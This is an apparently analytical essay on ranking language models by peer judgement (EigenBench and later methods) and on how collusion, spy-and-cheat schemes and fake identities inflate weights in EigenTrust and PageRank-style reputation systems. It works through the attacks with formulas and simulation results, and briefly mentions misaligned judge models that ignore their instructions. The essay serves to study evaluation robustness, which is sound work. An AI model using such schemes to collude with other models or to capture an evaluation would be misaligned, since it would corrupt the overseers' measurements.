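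Adding models changes both the competitors and the judges. Chang and colleagues started with four models and added Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or both, holding the average score of the original four constant. Most scores moved by 10 points or less. Grok 4 fell from 1501 to 1478 when both Claude models joined, dropping below GPT 4.1.

The largest run had 37 models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, and used 140,000 comparisons on kindness. To see how much the result depended on chance, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate samples of comparisons and measured the distance between the resulting weights as the sum of their absolute differences. A curve fitted to these distances gives about 0.08 for samples of 10,000 comparisons and 0.03 for 70,000. Halving the distance takes roughly four times as much data, as with most statistical averages. More data of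 the same kind does not correct a bias that the judges share.

With 37 judges, predictions also kept improving until the lenses and dispositions had about 30 numbers each. This suggests that the models' ideas of kindness vary in many ways, and that the final score is a compromise between them.

### Comparison with human judges

Chang and colleagues asked seven people, including some of the paper's authors, to compare answers from the same eight models on the kindness criteria. Each person gave about 400 verdicts across about 50 scenarios. The researchers fitted a separate row of endorsements to each person and each model, then measured the distance between rows as before. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They conclude that models match human judgements about as closely as people match one another's.

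The average distance between people, 0.3133, appears to be too low. The printed formula averages over all 7 × 7 = 49 pairings, including the seven that pair a person with themselves and so have a distance of zero. If the calculation followed the formula, the average over the other 42 pairings is 0.3133 × 49/42, or about 0.366. The distance between people and models needs no such correction, because none of its pairings match a judge with itself.

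The correction shifts the result in the models' favour. A distance of 0.313 means that moving about 16 per cent of one judge's endorsement would reproduce the other's row, and 0.366 means moving about 18 per cent. On this measure, a typical model is slightly closer to a typical person than another person is.

This doesn't establish that the models are better than people at representing human opinion. Fifty scenarios is fewer than two for each of the 28 possible pairs of models, and eight verdicts on the same two answers are not independent, so the human rows must contain a lot of chance variation. A distance between two people includes that variation twice, but a distance between a person and a model includes it only once, since the models gave far more verdicts. A judge with moderate views also has an advantage, even if it has little insight. If people's opinions scatter widely around an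 average, a judge near the average will be closer to most of them than they are to each other. One could check for this advantage by measuring each person's distance from a judge who endorses all eight models equally.

The comparison also covers individual models' judgements rather than the final weighted scores. It would be more direct evidence for EigenBench if those scores agreed with the consensus of a larger group of people. Chang and colleagues describe a version that mixes human judgements into the weights through restarts.

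### Comparison with an answer key

Chang and colleagues also tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, because, unlike kindness, it has an answer key. Fifteen models answered the questions and then judged one another by choosing between two models' answers to a question without being told which was correct. Two identical answers counted as a tie. The rest of the calculation was the same as for kindness.

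The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their GPQA accuracy and 12 in the opposite order. This is a Kendall tau of 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. A random ranking would do as well about once in 200,000 attempts, but judges with any knowledge of science should beat a random ranking.

The method was much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones. The nine most accurate models took the top nine places, and the four least accurate were in the right order. Of the 12 pairs ranked in the wrong order, 11 were among the top nine, where the tau was only 0.39. Five of those pairs involved Kimi K2, which was third by accuracy but eighth according to its peers. Grok 3 Mini, the most accurate model, came third, behind a Qwen model that was fourth by accuracy. The weights near the top were also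 very close, with 0.0758 for first place and 0.0737 for third.

Kimi K2's low position has at least two possible explanations. One is that a judge without the answer key tends to choose the answer it would have given, so a model that is right where most of its peers are wrong will lose comparisons it should win. This would be a serious weakness in a method for identifying the best model, because the best model is the most likely to be right when the others are wrong. The other is that Kimi K2 may have performed worse in the experiment than its listed accuracy, which appears to come from a public leaderboard rather than from marking the answers the judges saw.

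Success on science questions may not carry over to matters of taste or character. *CoEval* (2026) is another system in which a panel of models scores answers without labels. On science questions with definite answers, the panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with correctness. On summaries, their correlation with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text was 0.227. Part of the drop may come from that measure, which is a rough guide to quality. CoEval also ranked three models correctly, but a random ranking of three would be correct one time in six.

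GPQA is also a favourable case for endorsement weighting, because a model that answers science questions well can probably recognize good answers too. Chang and colleagues' result supports the assumption that good performers are good judges, but in a setting where that assumption was already plausible.

### Later versions and alternatives

The public leaderboard ValueArena (2026) builds on EigenBench's code and keeps its anonymous comparisons, but it calculates trust in judges differently. A judge gains trust by agreeing with the overall ranking in cases where another judge disagrees with it. Restarts spread part of the trust equally over all judges. The method relies on the overall ranking being broadly right instead of assuming that kind models are good judges of kindness. ValueArena acknowledges that a preference shared by the whole pool of judges will still look like the truth.

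ValueArena also addresses changing populations. Every run includes GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their average score is fixed at 1500. This makes runs easier to compare, but the same three models may be average on one trait and unusual on another. ValueArena's confidence intervals are probably too narrow when there are few scenarios, because they account for chance in the verdicts but not in the selection of scenarios.

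*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates the quality of the judges directly, by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The number measures how strongly the judge's verdicts depend on the difference in quality between two answers. A judge whose verdicts are nearly random gets a low number and has little influence on the ranking. In EigenBench, such a judge could keep a high weight if its own answers were good.

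*The Metanym Game* (2026) has models grade one another's work from 1 to 10 and estimates each judge's competence from how closely its grades follow the main pattern the judges share. This is a form of agreement weighting, although it also uses an eigenvector. The calculation first subtracts each judge's average grade, since otherwise the most lenient judges would rank highest. It assumes that the truth is the only thing the judges share, so it could rate a group of models from one company as competent because they have the same bias.

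Peer judgement has also become part of training. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), two models compete on a task while the others score their answers from 1 to 10. Each score is weighted in proportion to the judge's reputation, which rises when that model beats a rival. As in EigenBench, models earn influence as judges through their own answers. But competitors cannot judge their own contest, and reputations are updated after each contest rather than calculated once from all the verdicts.

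The assumption that models that answer well also judge well is weakest when the trait being scored is a bad one. If the constitution describes misalignment, EigenBench gives the most weight to the models that behave worst. *Side Effects of Character Training* warns that such models may not judge anything well, since they may ignore their instructions, and suggests that a plain average might be better in these cases. In one of its examples, a judge misunderstood the task of applying a constitution that rewarded taking pleasure in harm. The judge first praised an answer for fitting the criteria of ethical behaviour, then found that the answer met none of the criteria it checked.

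## When credibility weighting improves on a plain average

Weighting the judges can improve on a plain average only if the weights favour the better judges. EigenBench weights each judge by how its peers rate its answers, so it relies on good performers also being good judges.

### Do good performers judge well?

Chang and colleagues call this a key premise of their method, though they are more confident that it holds for kindness than for plain speaking. An editor who writes ornate prose may still be very good at spotting unnecessary words in other people's writing.

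Teachers who ask students to mark one another's work face the same question. Toby Walsh's PeerRank method, from 2014, weights each mark by the marker's own grade, which in turn depends on the marks that student receives. In many of Walsh's simulations this at least halved the error of a plain average, but the simulations assumed that students with higher grades mark more accurately. A 2013 study by Chris Piech and colleagues gives that assumption some support. It examined about 63,000 peer grades from online courses and found that students with higher scores tended to be more reliable graders. In a course, though, doing the work and marking it both require knowledge of the same material.

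The evidence on language models is less encouraging. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared 14 models' ratings of news summaries, chat responses and translations with human ratings. The best judge on all three tasks was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. On summaries, its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.566, compared with 0.530 for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through hard problems, was a worse judge than DeepSeek-V3 on every task, scoring 0.492 against 0.652 on chat responses. Size is an unreliable guide too. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, the verdicts of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters were close to random, while a Qwen model a tenth of that size was a useful judge.

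These comparisons are indirect, since neither study measured how well the judges themselves write summaries or chat. The GPQA questions would allow a direct test because they have an answer key. A researcher could take each pair of answers in which only one was correct, check which answer each judge chose, and see whether the judges who chose well also answered well. Chang and colleagues' results table gives each model's accuracy and weight, but not its success as a judge.

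The premise is unnecessary when there are human ratings to learn from. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such ratings to train predictors for ten language-model judges. The predictors estimate how likely each judge is to agree with human experts on a text, based on features such as its length, topic and readability. For each new text, the system selects the judges with the highest estimates and weights their scores by those estimates. Li and colleagues report that this matched human ratings better than fixed panels did, including panels that weighted judges by their past record. The approach needs expert ratings of similar texts, which rarely exist for traits like kindness.

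### How much the weights changed

Even if good performers are the better judges, weighting makes little difference when the weights are nearly equal. In the GPQA test, where 15 models judged one another's answers, the weights ranged from 0.048 to 0.076, compared with 0.067 for every model under equal weighting. The method moved only about 4.5 per cent of the total weight from the six lowest-weighted judges to the other nine.

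This limits how far the scores can be from a plain average. Each score is a weighted average of the endorsements a model receives, so moving 4.5 per cent of the weight can change it by at most 4.5 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest endorsements. If a model's endorsements ranged from 0.05 to 0.09, its score could change by no more than 0.002. That is enough to swap two nearly tied models, but not to move one from the bottom of the ranking to the top. In a simple vote among the same 15 judges, these weights could overturn a majority only if the split was 8 to 7. The kindness scores for eight models imply a larger shift, of about 10 per cent of the weight.

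Chang and colleagues explain why they prefer their weights to equal ones, but they do not appear to report scores for equal weights. Without that comparison, the GPQA result is evidence that models can rank one another fairly well, but it provides little evidence about whether weighting helped.

### The best weights for independent judges

In other settings, the best weights are far from equal. Suppose that several judges choose between two answers, that each answer is equally likely to be right beforehand, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. If a judge is right with probability p, its vote multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). To combine independent votes, one multiplies these factors, or equivalently adds their logarithms. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each judge has the weight

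log(p/(1 − p))

No other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

For example, three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, using natural logarithms. The first judge outweighs the other two together, so the weighted panel always follows it and is right 90 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right only 79.2 per cent of the time, because in 14.4 per cent of all cases the two weaker judges overrule the first when it is right, and in only 3.6 per cent do they correct it when it is wrong.

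Ranking the judges correctly is not enough to get this improvement, because the best judge also needs more than half of the total weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the other two judges can still outvote the best one, so every verdict is the same as under a majority vote.

A large weight is also risky if it goes to the wrong judge. Suppose the first judge controls the panel, but its accuracy is really 0.6, like the others'. The panel will be right 60 per cent of the time, whereas a majority vote would have been right 64.8 per cent.

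The formula gives zero weight to a judge that guesses at random and negative weight to one that is usually wrong. If a judge is right only 30 per cent of the time, its vote for one answer is evidence for the other. Endorsement weights cannot be negative, so endorsement weighting can at most ignore such a judge.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Without an answer key, agreement weighting can estimate the judges' accuracies from how often they agree with each other. Two independent judges with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the example above, the first judge agrees with each of the others 58 per cent of the time, and those two agree with each other 52 per cent of the time.

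These three rates are enough to recover the accuracies. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, each of which is the product of the two judges' values of 2p − 1. For the first judge, the square of that value is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 0.9.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Three judges with those accuracies would agree at the same rates. Choosing between the two solutions requires an assumption that cannot be checked against the verdicts, such as that most judges do better than chance.

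Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method takes the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth and scores every judge against it. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For each judge, it estimates a table of errors that records how often the judge gives each rating when another rating is correct. Iterative filtering applies a similar idea to numerical scores. It starts from the average score, gives more weight to judges whose scores are close to it, and recalculates the average. Colluders who agree with one another can capture either process.

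These methods evaluate judges by their verdicts rather than by their own answers, so they do not depend on good performers being good judges. A judge that writes badly but agrees with other careful judges can earn a high weight.

### Results from 2026

Ahn's AGORA is a recent version for ratings. It estimates a hidden quality for every item and, for every judge, how closely the ratings follow that quality and where the judge draws the line between one rating and the next. This lets it distinguish a severe judge from an inaccurate one. On a five-point scale it needs 5 numbers per judge, compared with 25 for Dawid and Skene's method. Ahn tested it on a panel of five models. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings:

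| | Summaries | Chat responses | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.416 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.555 | 0.695 | 0.423 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.426 |

On these full datasets, AGORA is only slightly better than Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. The difference is larger when there is little data. With 50 summaries instead of 1,600, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.529, hardly more than the plain average's 0.526, while AGORA scored 0.550.

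Weighting helped most when the judges varied widely in quality. Ahn took random panels of five or seven models and added up to eight judges that gave random ratings. On summaries, the plain average's score fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. With all 14 models and no random judges, AGORA scored 0.577 and the plain average scored 0.572. The 14-model plain average also beat AGORA with the original five judges, but the larger panel had better judges as well as more of them.

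Ahn proposes a way to tell in advance, without human ratings, whether weighting is worthwhile. The method measures how much each judge's average correlation with the other judges varies across the panel, relative to the mean. Across 60 panels, AGORA tended to gain more over a plain average when this variation was greater, with rank correlations of 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on chat responses.

Some of the gain that studies attribute to a weighted method may have another cause. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had eight small models compare summaries in pairs, and took the probability each model assigned to each choice from its internal calculations. Averaging each summary's chances of winning produced a rank correlation of 0.452 with human ratings. Fitting one consistent ranking to all the comparisons, with every judge counting equally, raised this to 0.494. Adding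 a weight for each judge raised it to 0.505. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from the consistent ranking and one fifth from the weights.

The best of the eight judges, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.504 by itself with the same kind of ranking. The weighted panel did about as well, and the unweighted panel did worse. The weighting is still useful because it used no human ratings, and identifying the best judge would require such ratings.

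*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* uses nearly the same model, but works from the judges' choices instead of these probabilities. It gives each judge k a number γ_k and each model i a quality score s_i. The log-odds that the judge prefers model i to model j are

γ_k (s_i − s_j)

In one panel of eight judges, γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. If one model's quality score were 1 higher than another's, the sharpest judge would prefer the better model 97 per cent of the time and the weakest 51 per cent. When a method weights such judges equally, more data can make its confidence intervals less reliable. In simulations, the unweighted method's 95 per cent intervals narrowed around the wrong scores as data increased, so they missed the true values more and more often.

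Six of those eight judges were weak and two were strong. Weighting them raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921, but the reference itself came from applying the weighted method to the full dataset, which gave that method an advantage. A comparison with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, is fairer. Across 20 models, the weighted ranking correlated with the human one at 0.996, and the unweighted ranking at 0.970. The weighted method also put GPT-4 first instead of third, which the study presents as a correction. However, GPT-4 led the next model by 0.003, and the margin of error on each score was about 0.2.

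### When judges share their errors

Most of these methods assume that judges make independent mistakes. Language models often make the same mistakes, because they learn from similar data and have similar designs. Suppose three judges on a panel of five are copies of one model, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The other two judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the copies and of each other. The copies always vote together and form a majority, so the panel is right 60 per cent of the time. Counting the three copies as one judge would make the panel right 83.2 per cent of the time, the best result possible from these votes.

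Weighting judges by agreement does not solve the problem. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority verdicts, which here are the copies' verdicts, so it scores the copies as perfect. The two better judges match those verdicts only 56 per cent of the time, so the method rates them little better than chance. It converges immediately, and the copies' verdicts determine the result.

Endorsement weighting also favours the copies if judges endorse those who agree with them. For example, if each judge divided its endorsement among the others in proportion to how often it agreed with each, the three copies would hold 66 per cent of the weight, compared with 60 per cent under equal weighting.

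Knowing the true accuracies would fix this example, but not the general problem. Under the weights for independent judges, the two better judges have a combined weight of 2.77 and the three copies 1.22. The copies then decide the result only when the better judges disagree, and the panel's accuracy rises to 83.2 per cent. But seven copies would have a combined weight of 2.84, enough to decide every vote, and the panel's accuracy would fall back to 60 per cent even though every judge's true accuracy was known.

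The weights in Qian and colleagues' method have a related weakness. They had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge matched human ratings of summaries, but 0.90 with how consistent the judge's preferences were. A judge is inconsistent when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. One that always favours the longer summary will never do this, even if its choices match human ratings poorly.

### Modelling the dependence

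One remedy is to estimate which judges tend to vote together. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For a given true answer, it makes the probability of a set of yes-or-no votes proportional to

exp(Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_j<k W_jk J_j J_k)

Here J_j is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The number h_j describes the judge's own tendency to vote yes, and the coupling W_jk describes how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. Without couplings, the judges are independent.

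If the couplings between judges are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote. A method that estimates the weights and couplings together can avoid treating redundant agreement as fresh evidence. If the couplings depend on the true answer, as they might if, for instance, one type of question triggers the same false belief in many models, the best rule must also account for which pairs of judges voted together.

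Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method can be much less accurate if it looks at judges one at a time. In their example, every judge votes yes half of the time whatever the truth is. When the true answer is no, the votes split about evenly. When it is yes, perhaps 80 per cent of the judges tend to vote the same way, but that majority is as likely to choose no as yes. Each judge's record is worthless, so a method based on those records can only guess whichever answer is more common overall. A rule that checks how lopsided the vote is will make almost no mistakes once the panel is large. The researchers extend the result to judges who are individually better than chance. These judges unite behind the wrong answer with some fixed probability, and a method that assumes they vote independently treats their agreement as decisive.

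Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than with the classical methods in tests of six language-model judges on relevance, toxicity and summary quality. The most flexible version of their method has many numbers to estimate, including 30 couplings, because six judges form 15 pairs and each pair has one coupling for each of the two possible true answers.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for common causes of judges' scores as well as links between pairs of judges. It assumes that scores reflect both the quality of an answer and confounders, which are hidden influences such as a liking for long answers. It first calculates how closely each pair of judges' scores are related after allowing for the scores of all the others. It then splits the resulting table into a part with few non-zero entries, which represents direct links between particular judges, and a part that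 represents a small number of hidden factors affecting many judges. Finally, it identifies one factor as quality and, in its version for continuous scores, weights the judges by how strongly their scores respond to that factor.

The factors can be separated mathematically if they affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns, but the mathematics does not identify which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues normally choose the factor that accounts for the most variation shared by the judges. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, this rule will select length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of answers that people have rated, or choosing the factor that affects all the judges most evenly. The second suggestion would not help if every judge favors longer answers.

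Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced errors by up to 26.8 per cent on 12 public benchmarks. Ahn found smaller improvements over the plain average when using CARE's default settings: 0.023 for summaries, 0.016 for chat responses and 0.002 for translations. Dawid and Skene's method did better on all three, even though it does not account for shared errors. Either shared errors had little effect in those tests or CARE failed to isolate them.

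### When most of the judges are wrong

A more basic objection is that a bad majority will endorse itself. If most judges mistake flattery for kindness, they will agree with one another and prefer one another's flattering answers, so both agreement weighting and endorsement weighting may reward them. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without correct answers, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. Some methods favour the majority by design. Ahn's program, for instance, reverses its scores if they correlate negatively with the plain average.

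Aaronson's definition of morality faces the same objection, since a wicked majority whose members cooperate with one another could count as moral. A defender can reply that the result depends on who supports whom as well as on how many people are on each side.

Endorsement weighting makes this reply precise. Suppose that seven poor judges give a share m of their endorsement to three good judges, and the good judges give a share n of theirs to the poor ones. Once the weights settle, the same amount must flow in each direction, so the poor judges' combined weight is

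n/(m + n)

The size of each group does not appear in this formula. If all the judges endorsed one another at random, m would be 0.3 and n would be 0.7, and the poor judges would have 70 per cent of the weight, as under equal weighting. But people can often recognise expertise they lack, as patients do when they trust a doctor. If the poor judges give 40 per cent of their endorsement to the good ones, and the good judges give 10 per cent of theirs to the poor ones, the poor judges' combined weight falls to 20 per cent. Endorsement weighting then does much better than a plain average, even though most of the judges are poor.

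The same formula can also make things worse. If the poor judges send only 10 per cent of their endorsement outside their own group, while the good judges send 40 per cent outside theirs, the poor judges end up with 80 per cent of the weight. The good judges lose influence because they give more of their endorsement to the other group. Information from outside the network can help, but a little may not be enough. If the restart probability is 0.15 and all the restarted weight goes to anchors among the good judges, the poor judges still hold 59 per cent.

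## How a colluding group raises its own score

Poor judges can end up with most of the weight by accident if they endorse the good judges less than the good judges endorse them. Colluders can cause this deliberately, because they decide how much they endorse judges outside their group.

### The group's total weight

The evaluators consist of a colluding group, whose total weight is x, and the honest judges. The honest judges give a share e of their endorsement to the group. The group gives a share d of its endorsement to the honest judges and keeps the rest. As before, a is the restart probability, and a share k of the restarted weight goes to the group.

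In each round, the honest judges hold 1 − x of the weight and send e of it to the group. The group holds x and passes 1 − d of it to its own members. Restarts scale both amounts down by 1 − a and then add ak. Once the weights settle, the group receives exactly as much as it holds:

x = (1 − a)[(1 − x)e + x(1 − d)] + ak

Solving for x gives

x = ((1 − a)e + ak) / ((1 − a)(e + d) + a)

Without restarts, this reduces to e/(e + d), which is the earlier formula for good and poor judges with different symbols. How the colluders divide their endorsement among themselves does not affect their total.

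Suppose 20 of 100 judges collude. The honest judges give the colluders only 5 per cent of their endorsement, so e is 0.05. The colluders endorse only one another, so d is 0. A restart is equally likely to land on any judge, so k is 0.2.

Without restarts, the group ends up with all the weight. The honest judges lose a twentieth of their remaining weight every round and never get any back, so after about 14 rounds they have lost half of what they started with. With a restart probability of 0.15, the group's total is 0.0725/0.1925, or 0.377.

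If the colluders had judged as the others do, they would have given 5 per cent of their endorsement to the group and 95 per cent to the honest judges. The denominator would then be 1 and the group's total 0.0725. Before colluding, the average colluder has less than a third of the weight of the average honest judge, and afterwards has 2.4 times the weight of the average honest judge.

The ratio of the two totals is the gain factor, the group's score when it colludes divided by its score when its members judge as the others do:

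1/(a + (1 − a)e)

The factor here is 5.2, and it can never exceed 1/a, which is about 6.7 when a is 0.15. The limit exists because collusion affects only how long the walker following the endorsements stays in the group, not how it gets there. If no endorsement leads out, the walker stays until the next jump, which comes after 1/a steps on average.

The gain factor depends on how much honest support the group has. In the table, a is fixed at 0.15, k at 0.2 and d at 0 for the colluding group.

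| Share of honest endorsement (e) | Total if members judge as others do | Total if they collude | Gain factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.200 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.377 | 5.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.625 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.791 | 1.7 |

Collusion multiplies a group's weight the most when nobody else endorses the group, but it only brings that weight back to 0.2, what the group would have had under equal weighting. Groups with some honest support gain less in proportion but end up with far more weight. A group that wants to control the result therefore has a reason to earn some outside endorsement before its members start endorsing only each other.

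The group also has to keep almost all of its endorsement among its own members. If the colluders in the example sent a fifth of their endorsement to honest judges, perhaps to look less suspicious, their total would fall from 0.377 to 0.2. If they sent half, it would fall to 0.117.

A higher restart probability lowers the limit. At 0.3 no group could multiply its weight by more than 3.3, but the weights would also depend less on what the honest judges think.

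These figures assume that e stays the same when the group starts to collude. In practice e may shift a little, because it is a weighted average over the honest judges, and their weights change when the group withdraws its endorsements.

### Raising one member's score

Some groups want to get one member to the top of a ranking more than they want to raise their total score. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, describe the simplest way to do this on the web, which is for a page and one partner to link only to each other. They report, citing earlier work, that this often raises the page's PageRank three- to fourfold.

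A short calculation agrees with that figure. With a restart probability of 0.15, 85 per cent of the page's weight reaches the partner and 85 per cent of that comes back, which is 72 per cent of the original. The same share returns on each further round trip. Adding the original weight and all the returns gives 1/(1 − 0.85²), so the page ends up with 3.6 times the weight it would have if its links never led back to it. The partner receives another 3.1 times that weight, which brings the total to 6.7, the limit of 1/a for the pair.

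EigenTrust scales each peer's ratings to sum to 1, but this does not stop a group from raising its own score, because each peer can still divide that total as it likes. An attacker whose ratings of honest peers add up to 10 can rate its partner at 990, which sends 99 per cent of its endorsement into the loop between them. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes cycles with large weights as the most effective attack on PageRank.

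With more helpers, the target can rise much further. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best arrangement for a spammer who controls one target page and a fixed number of supporting pages. Each supporting page links only to the target, the target links only to supporting pages, and any links the spammer can obtain from outside point straight at the target. By their formula, a target with 1,000 supporting pages and no outside links scores 460 times what it would if all pages had equal scores.

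Two spammers with such farms can each raise their target's score from 460 to 851 equal shares if the targets link to each other and stop linking to the supporting pages. The two farms' combined score stays at 2,002 equal shares for 2,002 pages, so the targets gain what the supporting pages lose, and the spammers don't care about the supporting pages. This fits the first row of the table above, where a closed group without outside support holds exactly its share of the restarted weight. The group's members can still decide who gets most of that weight.

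### Fake identities

The limit on the gain factor assumes that the group's share of the restarted weight is fixed. If restarts treat all accounts equally, a colluding group can increase its share by registering more accounts. In the example, adding 60 fake identities to the 20 colluders gives the group half of all accounts and raises k from 0.2 to 0.5. Its total weight rises from 0.377 to 0.610, enough to outvote all the honest judges. With 700 fake identities, its total weight would be 0.92.

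Nasrulin and colleagues point out that an attacker can gain without limit under ordinary PageRank even if no honest participant endorses it. The formula gives the same result. When e and d are both 0, the group's total equals k, which approaches 1 as the number of fake identities grows. The gain factor doesn't reflect this increase because it compares two totals with the same k.

Fake identities can therefore help an attacker by serving as partners in a loop, which requires only one, and by collecting restarted weight, which may require a great many. Hopcroft and Sheldon note that on a network as large as the web, an attacker would need a very large number of pages to collect a significant share of the restarts. Giving the restarted weight only to honest anchors makes k zero and removes this source of weight, but an attacker can still use loops.

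Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, tested such loops in a simulated online marketplace that used EigenTrust and gave the restarted weight to a fixed set of trusted users. Each of the ten simulations had ten attackers, who each exchanged endorsements with their own fake accounts. A single fake account raised an attacker's score measurably, and 50 fake accounts more than doubled it. Each additional account helped less than the one before, but the score kept rising because every new endorsement of a fake account took some of the share that would have gone to honest traders.

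In another arrangement, the fake accounts did not endorse the attacker in return, and its score fell because it had passed on its weight and received none back. Traupman also found that ordinary users could raise their scores without fake accounts by agreeing to give one another the highest possible ratings. He concluded that EigenTrust is vulnerable to collusion and called its published evaluation flawed.

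### EigenTrust's simulated attacks

In that evaluation, Kamvar and colleagues simulated small file-sharing networks under several kinds of attack. Their standard network had 63 good peers, including 3 anchors. Good peers mistakenly supplied a bad file 5 per cent of the time. The attackers linked to the ten best-connected peers they could find, so that the attackers would receive many requests. The researchers compared EigenTrust with a network in which downloaders chose at random among the peers offering a file.

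In the simplest attack, malicious peers acted separately, always supplying bad files and giving high ratings to anyone who sent them bad files. In the next, they formed a ring in which each member gave its whole endorsement to the next. Kamvar and colleagues varied the attackers' share of the network from 0 to 70 per cent in both cases. When 40 per cent of peers belonged to the ring, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad when peers chose download sources at random, compared with about 10 per cent under EigenTrust. The results for separate attackers were almost the same. The researchers attributed most of the remaining bad downloads to mistakes by good peers.

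Kamvar and colleagues cite these experiments to support their claim that EigenTrust works even when up to 70 per cent of peers collude. But the formula suggests that the attackers in this test could hardly have succeeded. They never supplied a good file, so honest peers gave them almost no endorsement, and e was close to 0. All the anchors were honest, so k was 0. A group with neither source of weight has a total of zero, whatever its size. The simulation does show that the anchors matter, since Kamvar and colleagues report that without them the ring greatly increased the attackers' weights. It provides little evidence about colluders who have some honest support.

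The 70 per cent figure also depends on the network calculating the weights correctly. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group with more than 40 per cent of the peers could influence the majority votes that determine each weight. They consider a group of that size unlikely unless one party floods the network with fake identities. They propose to prevent this by making each newcomer solve a puzzle that computers cannot.

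In the next attack, 20 colluders in a network with 53 good peers tried to earn some honest endorsement by supplying good files part of the time, while endorsing only one another. They did the most damage when half of their files were good, and 28 per cent of all downloads were then bad. Negative ratings count as zero, so a peer that mostly supplies bad files eventually loses all its honest endorsement, but one that supplies good and bad files equally often can keep some by luck.

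This camouflage required the attackers to supply some of the good files they wanted to keep off the network. Once more than about 20 per cent of their files were good, each further increase added more good downloads than bad ones.

Kamvar and colleagues describe two other attacks without simulating them. The first exploits EigenTrust's rule of reserving a tenth of its choices for newcomers. An attacker fills the pool of newcomers with thousands of fake identities and replaces each one after it supplies a bad file, so honest newcomers would almost never be chosen. In the second attack, a peer supplies 99 good files for every one that contains a virus. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust does not address this attack, since the peer's record would look excellent.

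### Earning trust for someone else

EigenTrust performs worst against an attack that uses two kinds of colluder, spies and cheats. The spies supply only good files, so honest peers endorse them. The spies then pass all of that endorsement to the cheats, who supply only bad files and endorse one another. This exploits EigenTrust's assumption that peers with good files also give honest ratings.

If the anchors are all honest and honest peers endorse only the spies, the spies earn the group's weight but keep only a fraction of it equal to the restart probability, *a*. The cheats get the rest, which is 85 per cent when *a* is 0.15.

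Kamvar and colleagues tried this with 63 good peers and 40 colluders, in ten mixtures of spies and cheats. With about 500 good uploads, the group caused about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of good uploads under camouflage. They expected attackers to prefer this strategy, but noted that EigenTrust still did better than random choice in every mixture. The group did almost as much damage with no spies as with many, so the results did little to reveal a serious weakness.

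Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007), in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, found a much larger effect. They used the same type of simulation with 100 good peers and 5 anchors, and good peers made mistakes 2 per cent of the time. They ran each test six times for 50 cycles and discarded the first 15 cycles. The table gives the percentage of downloads that were bad under EigenTrust:

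| Colluders' share of peers | Separate attackers | Closed group | Camouflage | Spies and cheats | Spies and disguised cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 23 | 6 |
| 25% | 7 | 7 | 11 | 39 | 15 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 10 | 22 | 56 | 36 |
| 70% | 14 | 15.5 | 25 | 60 | 50 |

When spies and cheats made up 10 per cent of the network, 23 per cent of downloads were bad, compared with 6 per cent when a closed group of the same size attacked. Even a closed group with 70 per cent of the peers did less damage than the spies and cheats did with 10 per cent. EigenTrust's good results against large groups therefore depend on all the colluders behaving badly in ways that honest peers can see.

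In the last column, the cheats also endorse good peers. Donato and colleagues added this variant because a group that endorses no outsiders is easier to detect. These endorsements weaken the attack, particularly when the group is small. They raise d in the formula, which means the cheats give away part of the weight that the spies earned.

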